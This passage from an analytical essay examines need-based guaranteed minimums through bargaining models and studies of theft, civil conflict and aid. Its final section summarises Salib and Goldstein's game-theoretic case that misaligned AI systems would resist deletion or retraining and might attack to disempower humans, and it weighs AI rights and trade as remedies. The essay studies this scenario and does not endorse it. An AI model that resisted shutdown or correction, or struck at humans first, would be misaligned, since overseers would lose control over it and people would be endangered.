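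Another objection is that the rich may have been unable to pay. According to the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, later research found that states lacked the means to collect redistributive taxes before they extended the vote. The economists Tim Besley and Torsten Persson note that a ruling elite may choose not to build a tax system that others could use against it. If so, the poor had a further reason to doubt any promise of transfers, since a stronger party can avoid paying by never acquiring the means to do so.

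Sharing power does not guarantee a minimum either. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their 2000 model that the elite cannot take the vote back, but their *Theory of Political Transitions* mentions many Latin American coups that aimed to reduce redistribution. The vote is also a poor match for a need threshold. In the example, the majority would set taxes at their limit and receive 50 units, 10 more than it needs, while a needy minority might still get nothing.

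### When there is not enough

The guarantee also depends on the total to be divided. The table shows what happens as that total falls, if war payoffs stay at 50 and 10 and each party still needs 40 units.

| Total | Nash division | Outcome minimum, at its cheapest | Does the stronger party prefer the minimum to war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 and 30 | 60 and 40 | Yes |
| 90 | 65 and 25 | 50 and 40 | It is indifferent |
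| 85 | 62.5 and 22.5 | 45 and 40 | No |
| 80 | 60 and 20 | 40 and 40 | No |
| 79 | 59.5 and 19.5 | Not enough for both | – |

A total of between 80 and 90 units is enough to meet both parties' needs, but a stronger party with linear utility would rather fight than provide the minimum. If the weaker party would also rather fight than accept less than 40, no fixed division can prevent a fight. Fearon's proof rules out this kind of deadlock for parties who dislike gambling.

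The deadlock depends on the assumption that a smaller total does not reduce what the stronger party could win by fighting. A drought that ruins the harvest would normally make war less profitable too. If the stronger party expected to win half of whatever there was to divide, it would do at least as well by providing the minimum whenever the total was 80 or more, so the gap would disappear. The stronger party's attitude to risk also matters. Suppose, as before, that any share below 40 units is worth nothing to it, reaching 40 is worth K, and each further unit is worth 1. The war lottery, which offers a 3 in 4 chance of 60 units, is then worth ¾(K + 20). If the total is 85, providing the minimum leaves the stronger party a certain 45 units, worth K + 5, so it would do this rather than fight if K were greater than 40.

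Below 80 units, the parties cannot both have enough, and Moehler's guarantee no longer applies. A self-interested party cannot reasonably be expected to starve for the sake of peace, but the stronger party is nowhere near starving if the parties fall back on the standard Nash solution, as they do in Moehler's 2010 version. With 79 units, it gets 19.5 more than it needs, while the weaker party gets less than half of what it needs. Even if the stronger party would have honoured the guarantee at 80 units, it no longer has to at 79.

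The guarantee therefore fails when the weaker party is most desperate and has least to lose by fighting. A rule meant to keep the peace would have to work in famine as well as in plenty, but such a rule is hard to derive from a theory based on need alone, because any division leaves at least one party with a reason to fight.

The parties could prepare for bad years by saving in good ones. If the total alternates between 100 and 70 units, they can store 10 in each good year and have 90 and 80 to divide. They could then give the weaker party 40 units every year, but the stronger party would get 50 and 40, an average of 45. If the stronger party could always expect 50 from war, it would refuse this arrangement. Saving therefore works only if bad years also reduce its war payoff or if it wants to avoid the risks of war.

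### Who decides what a party needs

A guarantee tied to need gives the weaker party a reason to exaggerate. Each extra unit of claimed need raises its share by half a unit under Moehler's rule and by a full unit under an outcome minimum, until the claim reaches 50 units and the stronger party has nothing left to gain from peace.

The stronger party can also gain by exaggerating its needs, because the guarantee applies only when there is enough to meet both parties' needs. Suppose it claims to need 61 units. With the weaker party's 40, the total is 101, so the 100 units available seem insufficient and the 2010 version of the rule reverts to the standard Nash solution. The stronger party then gets 70 units instead of 55. This gain of 15 units is more than the weaker party could get by exaggerating its needs.

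Someone therefore has to measure need independently of what the parties say. A doctor can estimate how much food a person requires, but it is harder to say how much housing or education belongs to a minimum standard of living. Both sides can gain from any room for disagreement, and people in a last-resort conflict have already failed to accept an arbitrator.

In *Need-based Justice in Social Exchange Networks*, Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2017) follow the political philosopher David Miller, who holds that something counts as a need of justice only if the members of a society have agreed that it should. A society with shared standards can use this test, but it is less useful in Moehler's last-resort conflicts, where the parties may have no such agreement.

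If the parties do not agree, power may decide whose needs count. Kittel and colleagues studied 162 students who divided 24 points in groups of three. Each student had to reach a threshold, known to the whole group, to earn more money in a later task. Two members could settle the division, but they were free to give points to the third. In some groups, all three members could negotiate with one another, while in others, two members could negotiate only with the one in the middle.

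When all three members needed 5 points, 78% of agreements in the groups with open negotiations met everyone's needs, compared with 64% in the groups with a powerful middle member. When a member other than the middle one needed 12 points and the total need was 18, these figures fell to 44% and 25%, although there were still enough points for everyone. The powerful member also reached its own threshold more often than the other two. Many students clearly cared about one another's needs, but they were less willing to meet large ones. The experimenters had set the thresholds, so nobody could suspect the others of exaggerating their needs, as people outside a laboratory surely would.

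A stronger party that could set the threshold alone would choose one that left its own share unchanged. It could appear to offer a guarantee by promising the weaker party a minimum outcome of up to 30 units, which the Nash division already provides, or a starting point of up to 10, which the weaker party already has.

### Rewarding threats

Under the standard Nash solution, each unit that a party adds to its war payoff raises its share by half a unit, so both sides have a reason to arm. Under Moehler's rule, the weaker party's starting point is 40 whether it expects 10 units from war or 35, so it gains nothing by becoming better at winning goods. But it still gains by becoming better at destroying them, because reducing the stronger party's war payoff from 50 to 40 would move the division from 55–45 to 50–50. The stronger party still gains half a unit for every unit it adds to its own war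 payoff.

An outcome minimum gives parties less incentive to arm. In the example, the weaker party's need determines the division, so it stays at 60–40 when either party's war payoff changes by a few units. Since this guarantee also requires less patience, it seems the better choice for parties who mainly want a stable peace.

A stronger party may still refuse to concede because, as Fearon notes, a leader who makes concessions in one dispute may appear unwilling to fight in the next. Suppose that the stronger party has separate disputes with ten weaker parties, each like the one in the running example. If it concedes the outcome minimum to all of them, it gives up 10 units each time, or 100 in total. If the others are bluffing and it can deter them by fighting the first, it loses only 20 units from that one war compared with the Nash division. But if all ten are desperate, fighting the first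 will not deter the rest, and it loses 200 units by fighting them all. The best policy again depends on private information about need.

The stronger party could avoid rewarding threats by paying everyone who falls below the threshold, whether or not they make threats. This is the main advantage of a general rule over a series of concessions. The disadvantage, for a selfish party, is that it also has to pay people who would never have caused trouble.

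In the 1990s, the economist Herschel Grossman modelled redistribution as a defence against appropriation and insurrection. Acemoglu and Robinson list his work among earlier models of political conflict related to their own. Such a defence is worthwhile to a property owner only if it costs less than the losses it prevents. Suppose that ten people are each 10 units short of what they need, and that each theft costs the owner 15 units, including damage. Giving everyone 10 units costs the owner 100, which is worthwhile only if at least seven of the ten would otherwise steal. If the owner could instead prevent all theft by hiring guards for 60 units, that would be the best choice whenever more than four people would steal. A purely selfish owner therefore has a reason to fund a guarantee only if desperate people are numerous, likely to act and expensive to stop by other means.

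Transfers can also make the recipient more dangerous. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon reports that one of the Finns' main reasons was fear that Stalin would use the islands to press them for more. The refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. A stronger party may likewise worry that the weaker one will spend its guaranteed share on weapons. This worry is more serious with a 55–45 division than with a 60–40 one, because a weaker party that needs 40 units can spend the extra 5 on weapons.

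But a transfer that strengthens the recipient also makes the agreement harder to break. Fearon observes that a rising state may have an incentive to give away some of its new strength so that its rival has less reason to attack. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the vote had a similar effect because it gave the poor the power to keep collecting what the rich had promised. The stronger party must therefore choose between a guarantee it could easily withdraw, which the weaker party has little reason to trust, and one the weaker party can defend, which could later force the stronger party to give up more than 10 units a round.

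## Evidence on need, guarantees and violence

A guarantee is worthwhile for a selfish party only if people who lack what they need are more likely to steal or fight, and giving them enough makes them less likely to do so. Bargaining models cannot establish whether these conditions hold. It would also help to know whether people agree to a minimum when they have the chance. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied these questions, but they were not testing a social contract theory, and some of their results are much more directly relevant to the argument than others.

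### Theft below a threshold

Poor people are more likely to steal, but this does not show that need causes theft, because something else could cause both. Radkani, Holton and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* by creating need in an online game. They based the game on a model of desperate theft by de Courson and Nettle, who were also on the team. Mishra and Lalumière had earlier found in experiments that people take more risks when the safe choice is unlikely to give them a required minimum, but those risks harmed nobody else.

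Four experiments involved 1,000 British and American adults, who played in sets of eight. In each round, the computer divided a set into two groups of four, and each player chose to cooperate, work alone or steal. In the first two experiments, cooperating earned 5 points if nobody stole, and working alone earned nothing. A thief had an even chance of winning 20 points or losing 40, an average loss of 10. Players started with 100 points, worth £2, and lost 50 pence for every round they spent below 100, so four such rounds could cost them the whole £2.

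In the first experiment, the odds of stealing were 2.6 times as high below the threshold as above it. (The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.) But since everyone had started at the threshold, the players below it had lost points, and people often take risks to recover losses. Some were below it because they had already tried to steal and failed. So in the later experiments, some participants played without a penalty for having too few points. The table shows the odds of stealing below the threshold divided by the odds above it.

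| Experiment | Players | With a penalty below the line | Without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 2.63 | – |
| 2 | 160 | 3.77 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 183 | 3.33 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 573 | 2.75 | 1.32 |

These effects are large. If one player in five stole when above the threshold, an odds ratio of 3.33 would mean that about 45% stole when below it. The third experiment gives the clearest evidence that the threshold itself caused the increase, because having fewer points affected stealing there only when it carried a penalty.

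The evidence was weaker in the second experiment, where the penalty seemed to discourage theft above the line at least as much as it encouraged theft below it. If so, people with just enough might be especially cautious, which would strengthen the objection that a party with 40 units will not fight for 45. But the third and fourth experiments showed no clear sign of this caution.

De Courson and Nettle's model also predicted that harsher punishment would hardly deter desperate players. When Radkani and colleagues doubled the fine from 15 points to 30, the odds of stealing below the threshold fell by about half, although the data are also compatible with no effect. The larger fine cost a player 30 cents, while a round below the threshold cost only 20, so these players still had something to lose. If real shortfalls also leave people with something to lose, a stronger party may be able to deter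 needy people instead of paying them.

The fourth experiment tested whether inequality leads to theft. In some sets, all eight players started just above the threshold, while in others half started above it and half below, with the same average. Over the whole game, inequality made no clear difference to stealing. Players who started with 180 points could reach the threshold of 200 in four rounds by cooperating, and many of those who started below it recovered. In the first four rounds, the odds of stealing were about twice as high in the unequal sets, but the researchers examined those rounds separately only after their planned analysis had found little.

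Unequal sets did not become less trusting either, even in the early rounds. This is a weak point, because the stronger party's selfish interest in ending desperation came from the collapse of trust in de Courson and Nettle's simulations. They acknowledge that their simulations always ended with almost complete trust or none, unlike real societies, which differ gradually. The first experiment did find less trust where more players were below the threshold, but theft in the previous round accounted for only about a quarter of the difference.

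The players risked a few pounds, could not negotiate and could hurt one another only by stealing. They had something like threshold preferences because the experimenters built a threshold into their pay. The results show how people behave when there is a threshold, but not that hunger or unpaid rent works the same way. Radkani and colleagues regard this as a key open question.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

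Dube and Vargas Duque (2013), in *Commodity price shocks and civil conflict*, studied violence on a much larger scale, in Colombia's civil war. They examined how changes in the prices of the country's exports affected fighting between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. They used records from almost 1,000 municipalities between 1988 and 2005, and compared places that grew a lot of coffee with places that grew little or none.

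War can raise the price of coffee by disrupting the harvest, so the researchers used price changes caused by exports from Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. Farmers may also plant coffee where there is less fighting, so the researchers used rainfall and temperature to predict where it would grow.

The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. Dube and Vargas estimate that this led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more deaths in the average coffee-growing municipality, relative to places without coffee. Wages and working hours also fell more in the coffee regions. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size, since an earlier draft, *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2009), put the increases at only 4% to 8%.

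Their explanation is that low wages make it cheaper to recruit fighters. The paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the minimum wage. Guerrillas received food and clothing, and interviews with former fighters suggest that this attracted recruits when work was scarce.

This is close to the argument from need, but it does not require a need threshold. Suppose two farm workers each expect 10 units from fighting. One has linear utility and will leave to fight only when his wage falls below 10. The other has threshold preferences and may leave while his wage is still 30. The coffee study's finding that violence increases when incomes fall fits both workers. The difference matters to a stronger party, which could keep the first worker at peace for 11 units but might have to pay the second 40.

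Oil prices had the opposite effect. They rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in oil-producing municipalities increased by a further 14% on average. There was more to take in these places, although people there had not become needier. Municipal revenue from oil rose, and so did kidnappings of politicians and other local leaders. Dube and Vargas quote a journalist who said that the main pipeline had many holes in it.

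They found the same contrast in six other industries. Violence fell when the prices of sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco rose, and increased when coal and gold prices rose. Farming employs many people, so higher crop prices raise their wages, whereas higher oil prices mainly increase the amount armed groups can seize.

Need is therefore not the only cause of fighting, and the oil results cast doubt on the hope that growth will make peace more attractive. Growth from oil revenue may increase what a party can win by war as well as what it can gain from peace. The way a guarantee reaches people could matter for the same reason. People can fight over food in a government warehouse, as they can over oil, but those who receive regular wages risk losing them if they fight.

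### India's employment guarantee

India offers a test of a guarantee paid as wages. A 2005 law entitles rural households to 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage. The government introduced the scheme in stages, starting in the poorest districts, some of which were centres of a long Maoist insurgency.

A poor monsoon lowers farm incomes, and before the workfare scheme it also tended to bring more violence. *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (Fetzer 2020) finds that the scheme made incomes less dependent on harvests, which broke the link between poor harvests and conflict. Violence remained lower afterwards. IGC's summary of early results, *Can workfare programmes moderate violence?*, likewise reports that the overall relationship between monsoon rain and conflict disappeared under the scheme.

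Fetzer told SabrangIndia, an Indian news site, that conflict fell by up to 50% in the districts that depended most on the monsoon. The study covered ten states between 2005 and 2014. The 50% figure is the largest reduction, not the average, but even a smaller effect would matter in a conflict that caused more than 5,000 casualties between 2007 and 2013.

The link with rain makes the finding more convincing than a fall in violence alone would be. More police might also have reduced the fighting, but it is less obvious why they would have stopped it from varying with the weather. However, another policy that helped farmers in dry years could have had the same effect. The early summary also left open whether people took up more of the work when the rains failed, as they should if the scheme served as insurance.

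In the running example, suppose the weaker party earns 45 units in a good year and 25 in a bad one. A scheme that offers it another 15 units for work brings it up to 40 in bad years. In good years it has enough and may prefer to spend its time on its own land. Requiring work therefore discourages people from exaggerating their needs, because those with something better to do have little reason to claim. But the scheme does nothing for those who are too old or ill to work and have no relative who can. A state that cared only about preventing violence might well accept this gap, since these people are also the least able to fight.

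*Fighting Maoist violence with promises* reports that the same scheme increased violence in the short run, mainly because the police attacked more often. The police also captured more Maoists. The study suggests that the scheme led civilians to help the police.

This does not necessarily contradict Fetzer, because a period of successful police attacks could come before a longer decline in violence. But the two studies describe different routes to peace. In Fetzer's account, people with a secure income have less reason to fight. If civilians instead help the police to defeat the rebels, the guarantee brings peace by strengthening the state, which was already the stronger party. That may be a poor bargain for the civilians in the long run, because once the rebels are gone, the state has less reason to fear unrest and so less selfish reason to keep paying.

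### Two programmes in the Philippines

Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston found that one programme for the poor in the Philippines increased violence and another reduced it. The first, studied in "Aid Under Fire" (2014), gave grants for small public projects that villagers chose themselves. Only municipalities below a certain poverty line could take part, so the researchers compared places just poor enough to qualify with places that narrowly missed out. The places that qualified suffered many more casualties, mostly in attacks that insurgents started while officials were still preparing the programme. The insurgents probably wanted to sabotage it before it could weaken their support.

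The second study, "Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence" (2016), examined payments to poor families who sent their children to school and attended health checks. Some villages, chosen at random, could receive the payments before others. In the first nine months, the villages with payments had substantially fewer violent incidents than those without, and the insurgents lost influence there. Because the villages were chosen at random, this study has the strongest design of the field studies discussed here, although Crost and his colleagues could not rule out that some of the fighting had moved to other villages.

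Public projects take a long time to prepare and give insurgents an obvious target, while cash goes directly to families. This probably explains some of the difference, but the programmes also differed in many other ways, and neither study compared the two forms of aid in the same place.

The earlier models treat the weaker side as a single party, which the first Philippine study shows can be misleading. Hungry villagers and the insurgents who claim to fight for them have different interests. If another 10 units would content the villagers, the insurgents stand to lose their supporters and may attack to stop the payment, even if nobody would spend the money on weapons. A stronger party that offers enough to satisfy everyone in need may therefore still have to fight people who are not in need.

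The political scientist Christoph Zürcher (2017) reviewed 19 studies and found that aid in civil wars was more likely to increase violence than to reduce it, and that it helped mainly in areas that were already fairly secure. This fits the model in which agents fight as well as steal, which suggests that a minimum works better before violence starts than afterwards. The finding is a problem for Moehler, whose rule is meant for people who are already prepared to fight. But most of the aid in these studies was not guaranteed, so the review may be weak evidence about a minimum that recipients could count on.

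The governments of India and the Philippines had reasons besides fear to help the poor. Poor people vote, and some officials presumably thought it wrong to let them go hungry. A selfish ruler could use the field studies to estimate what a guarantee might achieve, but the studies don't show whether such a ruler would have paid for one.

### Choosing an income floor

Laboratory experiments can show more directly what people agree to. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer describe experiments in which groups of five students had to agree on a principle for distributing income. They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. The students discussed these options before they knew which income they would receive, and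 their choice affected how much the experimenters paid them.

An example with two parties shows how the first three principles differ. Suppose they can choose among divisions of 90 and 20, 62 and 40, and 48 and 45. The first has the highest average and the third has the highest minimum. With a floor of 40, the second is best, because it has the higher average of the two divisions that give both parties at least 40.

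A large majority of the groups chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed floor, and almost none chose Rawls's difference principle, which would maximise the lowest income. This is good evidence for Waldron's view that a floor removes much of what people find objectionable in utilitarianism. It also shows that people with different opinions can agree on a minimum, and even on its level, without an outside authority to set it.

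But the experiment tests the insurance argument, because the students chose without knowing whether they would be rich or poor. A party that knows it can get 70 units doesn't face that uncertainty. The students could also appeal to fairness in their discussions, so it is hard to tell how many supported the floor out of caution and how many because they thought it was right.

The experiment with 162 students described earlier is closer to real bargaining, because the participants knew their needs and positions before they negotiated. Kittel and colleagues compared the results with a version of the Nash solution that gives more weight to people with more possible partners. If everyone is selfish, this theory predicts that two people will reach an agreement and leave the third with nothing. Those two would split the points equally when all three people can negotiate with one another, and about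 83 to 17 when one person controls the negotiations.

Most agreements instead met everyone's needs. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a guaranteed minimum, but it supports the contractarian argument less than it may seem to. The third person could not reject the agreement or punish the other two, so fear cannot explain why they shared. The participants were evidently not the purely self-interested agents the argument is meant to persuade.

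### Outsiders with large needs

If people meet one another's needs out of goodwill, they might do so less readily for strangers. In *Need-based Justice beyond Close Social Ties*, Kittel, Schwaninger and Szendrö (2022) tested this with 360 students in Hamburg. Most of the students first solved a word puzzle in teams of three, a task that made teammates feel closer to one another in a separate test. The students then divided 24 points in groups of three, under much the same rules as the 162 students. Some groups were made up of teammates, some of strangers, and some of two teammates and an outsider.

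Each group bargained eight times. The three members' needs always added up to 15 points, so there was enough for everybody, but the needs ranged from 5 points each to 0, 1 and 14. The two members who settled a division gained nothing financially by meeting the third member's need.

The groups met everyone's needs in 74% of cases, and groups of strangers did about as well as groups of teammates. They did worse as needs became more unequal, presumably because large needs require larger sacrifices. Two selfish students could take 12 points each. To meet the third student's need, they must give up an average of 2.5 points each if that student needs 5, and 7 each if that student needs 14.

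Groups met an outsider's small or moderate need about as often as a teammate's, but they met an outsider's large need significantly less often. Groups also became less likely to meet everyone's needs in later rounds, even after Kittel and colleagues allowed for how unequal the needs were. The researchers had expected the difference between teammates and outsiders to fade as the groups went on bargaining.

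The participants were students playing for small sums, and a shared word puzzle is a much weaker tie than a common religion or nationality. Still, the result suggests that goodwill is least reliable in the kind of case Moehler designed his rule for, where people with little in common make large claims on one another. People would then need a self-interested reason to protect the person in need, and in this experiment they had none, because the outsider could not retaliate.

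An experiment closer to Moehler's theory would allow the person left out to destroy some of the others' points. To make two selfish students meet a need of 14, the outsider would have to be able to destroy more than 14 of the 24 points. Fear would be the likely reason if offers rose to the outsider's need only when the threat was that large. If offers rose that high under much smaller threats, the students would probably have a motive besides self-interest.

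## Animals, states and AI systems

The argument for a guaranteed minimum applies to any agent, human or not, that has a need threshold, can do enough harm that others would rather give it a minimum share, has the foresight to value lasting peace above a single victory, and can hold a share of goods and keep an agreement about it. Most adults have all of these features, at least when they act together. Animals, states and AI systems each have some of them and lack others, or have them in an unfamiliar form.

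### Animals with nothing to lose

When two animals dispute a territory, the one that already holds it usually wins. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker argued in 1976 that ownership could settle such disputes even if owners were no stronger than intruders. In their model, winning is worth V and the loser of a fight suffers harm C. An intruder with an even chance of beating an owner that fights back gets (V − C)/2 on average if it fights and nothing if it retreats, so retreating is better when V is less than C. Once nearly all the animals fight as owners and retreat as intruders, natural selection keeps them doing so.

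Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that V and C depend on what the other animals do. If they all respect ownership, a territory is worth more (V is higher) because its holder will keep it. An intruder also has less to lose by fighting (C is lower), because if it always retreats it may never breed anyway. Animals with no prospects under the rule therefore have nothing to lose by breaking it, which Grafen calls the "desperado effect".

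The effect can be strong. Suppose an owner can expect 4 more offspring, an animal that keeps retreating can expect 0.2, and the loser of a serious fight dies. Fighting is then worthwhile for an intruder with more than a 5% chance of winning, so respect for ownership breaks down even if owners are much better fighters. If territories changed hands often, an owner might expect only 2.5 offspring and a retreating animal 1.5, and the intruder would need more than a 60% chance.

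The effect occurs only when territories last for some time, animals need one to breed, and vacant ones are rare. Speckled wood butterflies, which compete for patches of sunlight on the ground, probably meet none of these conditions. The patches appear and disappear within hours, so a butterfly that retreats can soon find another.

Grafen calls a difference between contestants "divisive" if respecting it means that some animals will always lose from some point in their lives onwards. Adult size is divisive, because the smallest adult will never be larger. Age is not divisive if the older animal always wins, because the young can expect to grow old and would risk that future by fighting. If the younger animal always won, the old would have no reason to avoid fighting.

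Age in this example works like Moehler's veil of uncertainty, since those who lose now may win later. Size works like a fixed order of strength. The earlier objection to the veil was that people who know they will always be strong don't need a guarantee. Grafen argues that those who know they will always be weak have no reason to keep the peace. If both are right, a permanent hierarchy makes the strong least willing to offer a minimum to the people most likely to fight without one.

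Grafen also explains why this may be hard to see. An intruder may approach many owners to assess their strength before it seriously fights the weakest. An observer would record many retreats and perhaps one real fight, and might conclude that intruders respect ownership. A lack of open conflict among people with no prospects could mislead observers in the same way.

The theory of risk-sensitive foraging applies the reasoning of the war lottery to hungry animals. If a small bird would starve overnight on the food from a steady source, it should switch to an uncertain source that might provide enough, even if that source yields less on average. Experiments have given mixed results, so the theory is better evidence that switching would make sense than that animals generally do it.

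Both theories explain why an animal might take desperate risks without assuming that it reasons about them, since natural selection can favour the behaviour. But the contractarian argument needs more than a motive to fight. An owner could gain by giving up part of its territory only if the intruder then left it in peace, and neither animal can offer or accept such terms. The desperado effect therefore produces fighting, and Grafen expects the total loss from fighting to rise roughly in proportion to the number of animals without territories.

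### States

States can hold goods, plan for decades and sign treaties, so they seem much better suited to a contract than animals. They also have no common enforcer, which is the situation the argument was designed for. But it is less clear what a state needs.

A state can survive a famine that kills many of its people, and it can also collapse while they remain well fed. If a stronger state guaranteed a weaker one 40 units, the weaker government might spend them on its army and let its people go hungry. The guarantee would then remove the government's reason to fight without meeting the needs that were supposed to justify the guarantee.

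A state's needs also depend on its aims. In 1941, the United States cut off oil exports to Japan, which had relied on them for most of its supply. Japan's leaders expected their reserves to run out and chose to attack a much stronger country while they still had fuel. This fits the earlier point that a party which expects to become too weak has a reason to fight early. But Japan needed much of the oil for its war in China, which was the reason for the embargo. A guarantee that covered this need would have helped Japan try to conquer China.

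Hobbes thought states needed a social contract less urgently than individuals did. He observes in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* that sovereigns are always armed and watching one another, but that this protects their subjects' industry and so does not lead to the misery of the state of nature. Unlike a solitary person in Hobbes's state of nature, a state can often survive without an agreement.

Uncertainty about the future is also weaker among states. There are only about two hundred of them, and a great power can often expect to remain stronger than a given neighbour for decades. In Grafen's terms, military rank among states is close to a divisive difference. The argument seems most promising for states that are fairly equal or that can do serious damage even in defeat, but such states can usually get good terms without a special rule about need.

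### People and AI systems without a contract

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They consider future systems that are roughly as capable as people, can anticipate what others will do, and are "misaligned", meaning that they pursue goals people do not want them to pursue. The argument applies whether or not such systems are conscious, as long as they respond to incentives.

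Under current law, an AI system belongs to whoever made it. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would do better to replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80%. Deleting or retraining the old system would prevent it from achieving its goals, so it has an incentive to resist. Governments would probably help the owner, which gives the system an incentive to act against people in general. People can foresee this too, so they have a further reason to act first.

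Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each player can either attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or leave the other alone. The table lists the humans' payoff first.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

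This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 2,000 in total instead of 6,000.

In the peace game described earlier, neither party can gain by surprising an opponent who wants peace. Salib and Goldstein's game is more severe because they assume that the side that strikes first has a large advantage. They acknowledge that other games are possible, including one in which each side would keep the peace if it expected the other to, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Choosing the hardest case is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it gives no reason to think that conflict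 is as likely as the model implies.

Salib and Goldstein argue that penalties won't deter an AI system that already expects its owner to delete it, because it has nothing more to lose. De Courson and Nettle's desperate thieves ignored harsher fines for much the same reason.

### Protection without a right to bargain

The closest thing to a guaranteed minimum in Salib and Goldstein's analysis is a set of basic protections for an AI, such as a right not to be deleted or given new goals. Even with these protections, the owner could make the AI work almost entirely for the owner's purposes. The protections resemble an outcome minimum, because they rule out the worst results for the AI without giving it a share in anything more.

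In their model of such a law, humans either exploit the AIs or leave them alone, and the AIs either obey or attack. If humans exploit obedient AIs, the humans get 3,500 and the AIs get 1,500. The other payoffs are unchanged, so AIs that attack while humans exploit them get 1,000. The AIs therefore obey, and the humans exploit them because they would get only 3,000 by leaving them alone. The result is peaceful and better for both sides than war.

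Salib and Goldstein think this peace is fragile. The AIs must get more than 1,000 to obey, and the humans must get more than 3,000 to go on exploiting them, so exploitation must produce more than 4,000 in total. If an attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, and exploitation also produced 3,999 in total, no level of protection could satisfy both conditions.

But the humans need more than 3,000 only because the two sides choose at the same time. Suppose instead that the humans choose first and the AIs respond, and that the law secures 1,500 of the 3,999 for the AIs, leaving the humans 2,499. The AIs obey, because an attack would bring them only 1,000. The humans would prefer to leave obedient AIs alone and get 3,000, but they foresee that the AIs would then attack and leave them with nothing, so they settle for 2,499. In this version of the game, a bare minimum keeps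 the peace at any level between 1,000 and 2,999, provided that the AIs believe it will last.

That proviso is the more serious problem. Humans could grant the protections while they are afraid and withdraw them later, and every improvement in the AIs' treatment takes something from the humans. Salib and Goldstein therefore describe such rights as roughly zero-sum. This is true of the choice between mild and harsh exploitation, but not of the choice between exploitation and war, since both sides gain by avoiding war. The promise is hard to believe because, once the danger has passed, the humans will compare mild exploitation with harsh exploitation rather than with war.

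If humans expect AI systems to become more powerful, humans also have a reason to attack while they are still stronger, as in Fearon's example of the declining party. The AIs can foresee this, so a protection may not reassure them even if humans sincerely intend to keep it.

### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems, like companies, should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. These rights are meant to give AI systems a legal standing from which to bargain. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals.

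Without enforceable contracts, even simple trade can be a prisoner's dilemma. If a buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gets 3. If only one performs, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so neither performs and both get 1. A court changes this by making the cheat pay damages. Salib and Goldstein suppose that a breach then leaves both parties with 2, so each does better by keeping the contract.

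The two sides could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a contract for a vaccine, and the two sides can make many such contracts. Each contract is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 contracts each has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack. An attack would end the trade, so each side has a selfish reason to leave the other intact.

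Property rights matter because a contract is worth little to a party whose earnings anyone may seize. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Their lenders could lose money too, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. The right to sue for deliberate harm serves a similar purpose, because a party free to destroy its trading partner can turn any offer into a threat.

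There is some evidence that trade encourages peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha, who found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In a randomised experiment he ran with Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but the people studied already had courts, a shared history or both, so the findings are only weak evidence of how an AI system would respond.

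Of the positions in the earlier debate, this proposal is closest to Narveson's view that people should respect one another's persons and property but have no duty to help. It therefore has the weakness that Buchanan showed with his example of the poor producer, since a right to trade gives a party a reason to keep the peace only if that party has something to sell.

### How much trade would be enough

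The figure of 1,667 contracts does not include the possibility that the parties care less about later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that doing so would generally just mean that more contracts were necessary. But if each contract is worth only 0.999 times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and no number of contracts is enough. For some number to be enough, the factor has to be above 0.9994.

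This is less demanding than it sounds if the parties trade often. A thousand contracts a year are worth about 3,000. If the parties value next year's trade at 0.9 of this year's, all future trade is worth about 30,000, which is six times the value of a surprise attack. The important factor is therefore how much the parties can trade within the period they care about.

Only future trade can deter an attack. In the model, a party that attacks receives 5,000 in total, as though it lost its earlier earnings. A real attacker might keep those earnings and take the 5,000 as well. Each side would then always need to expect at least 1,667 more contracts, and the peace would become unstable once either side could foresee the end of trade. Salib and Goldstein note that their result requires an indefinite series of contracts.

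Even with enough trade, war remains an equilibrium, because a party that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein argue that the standard criteria for selecting an equilibrium favour trade, including Harsanyi and Selten's test of risk dominance. That depends on how much trade there is. Suppose that a party believes the other will trade with probability p, and that all the trade is worth T to it. It does better to trade if

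pT > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

| Contracts | Value of trade to each side | How likely the other side must be to trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

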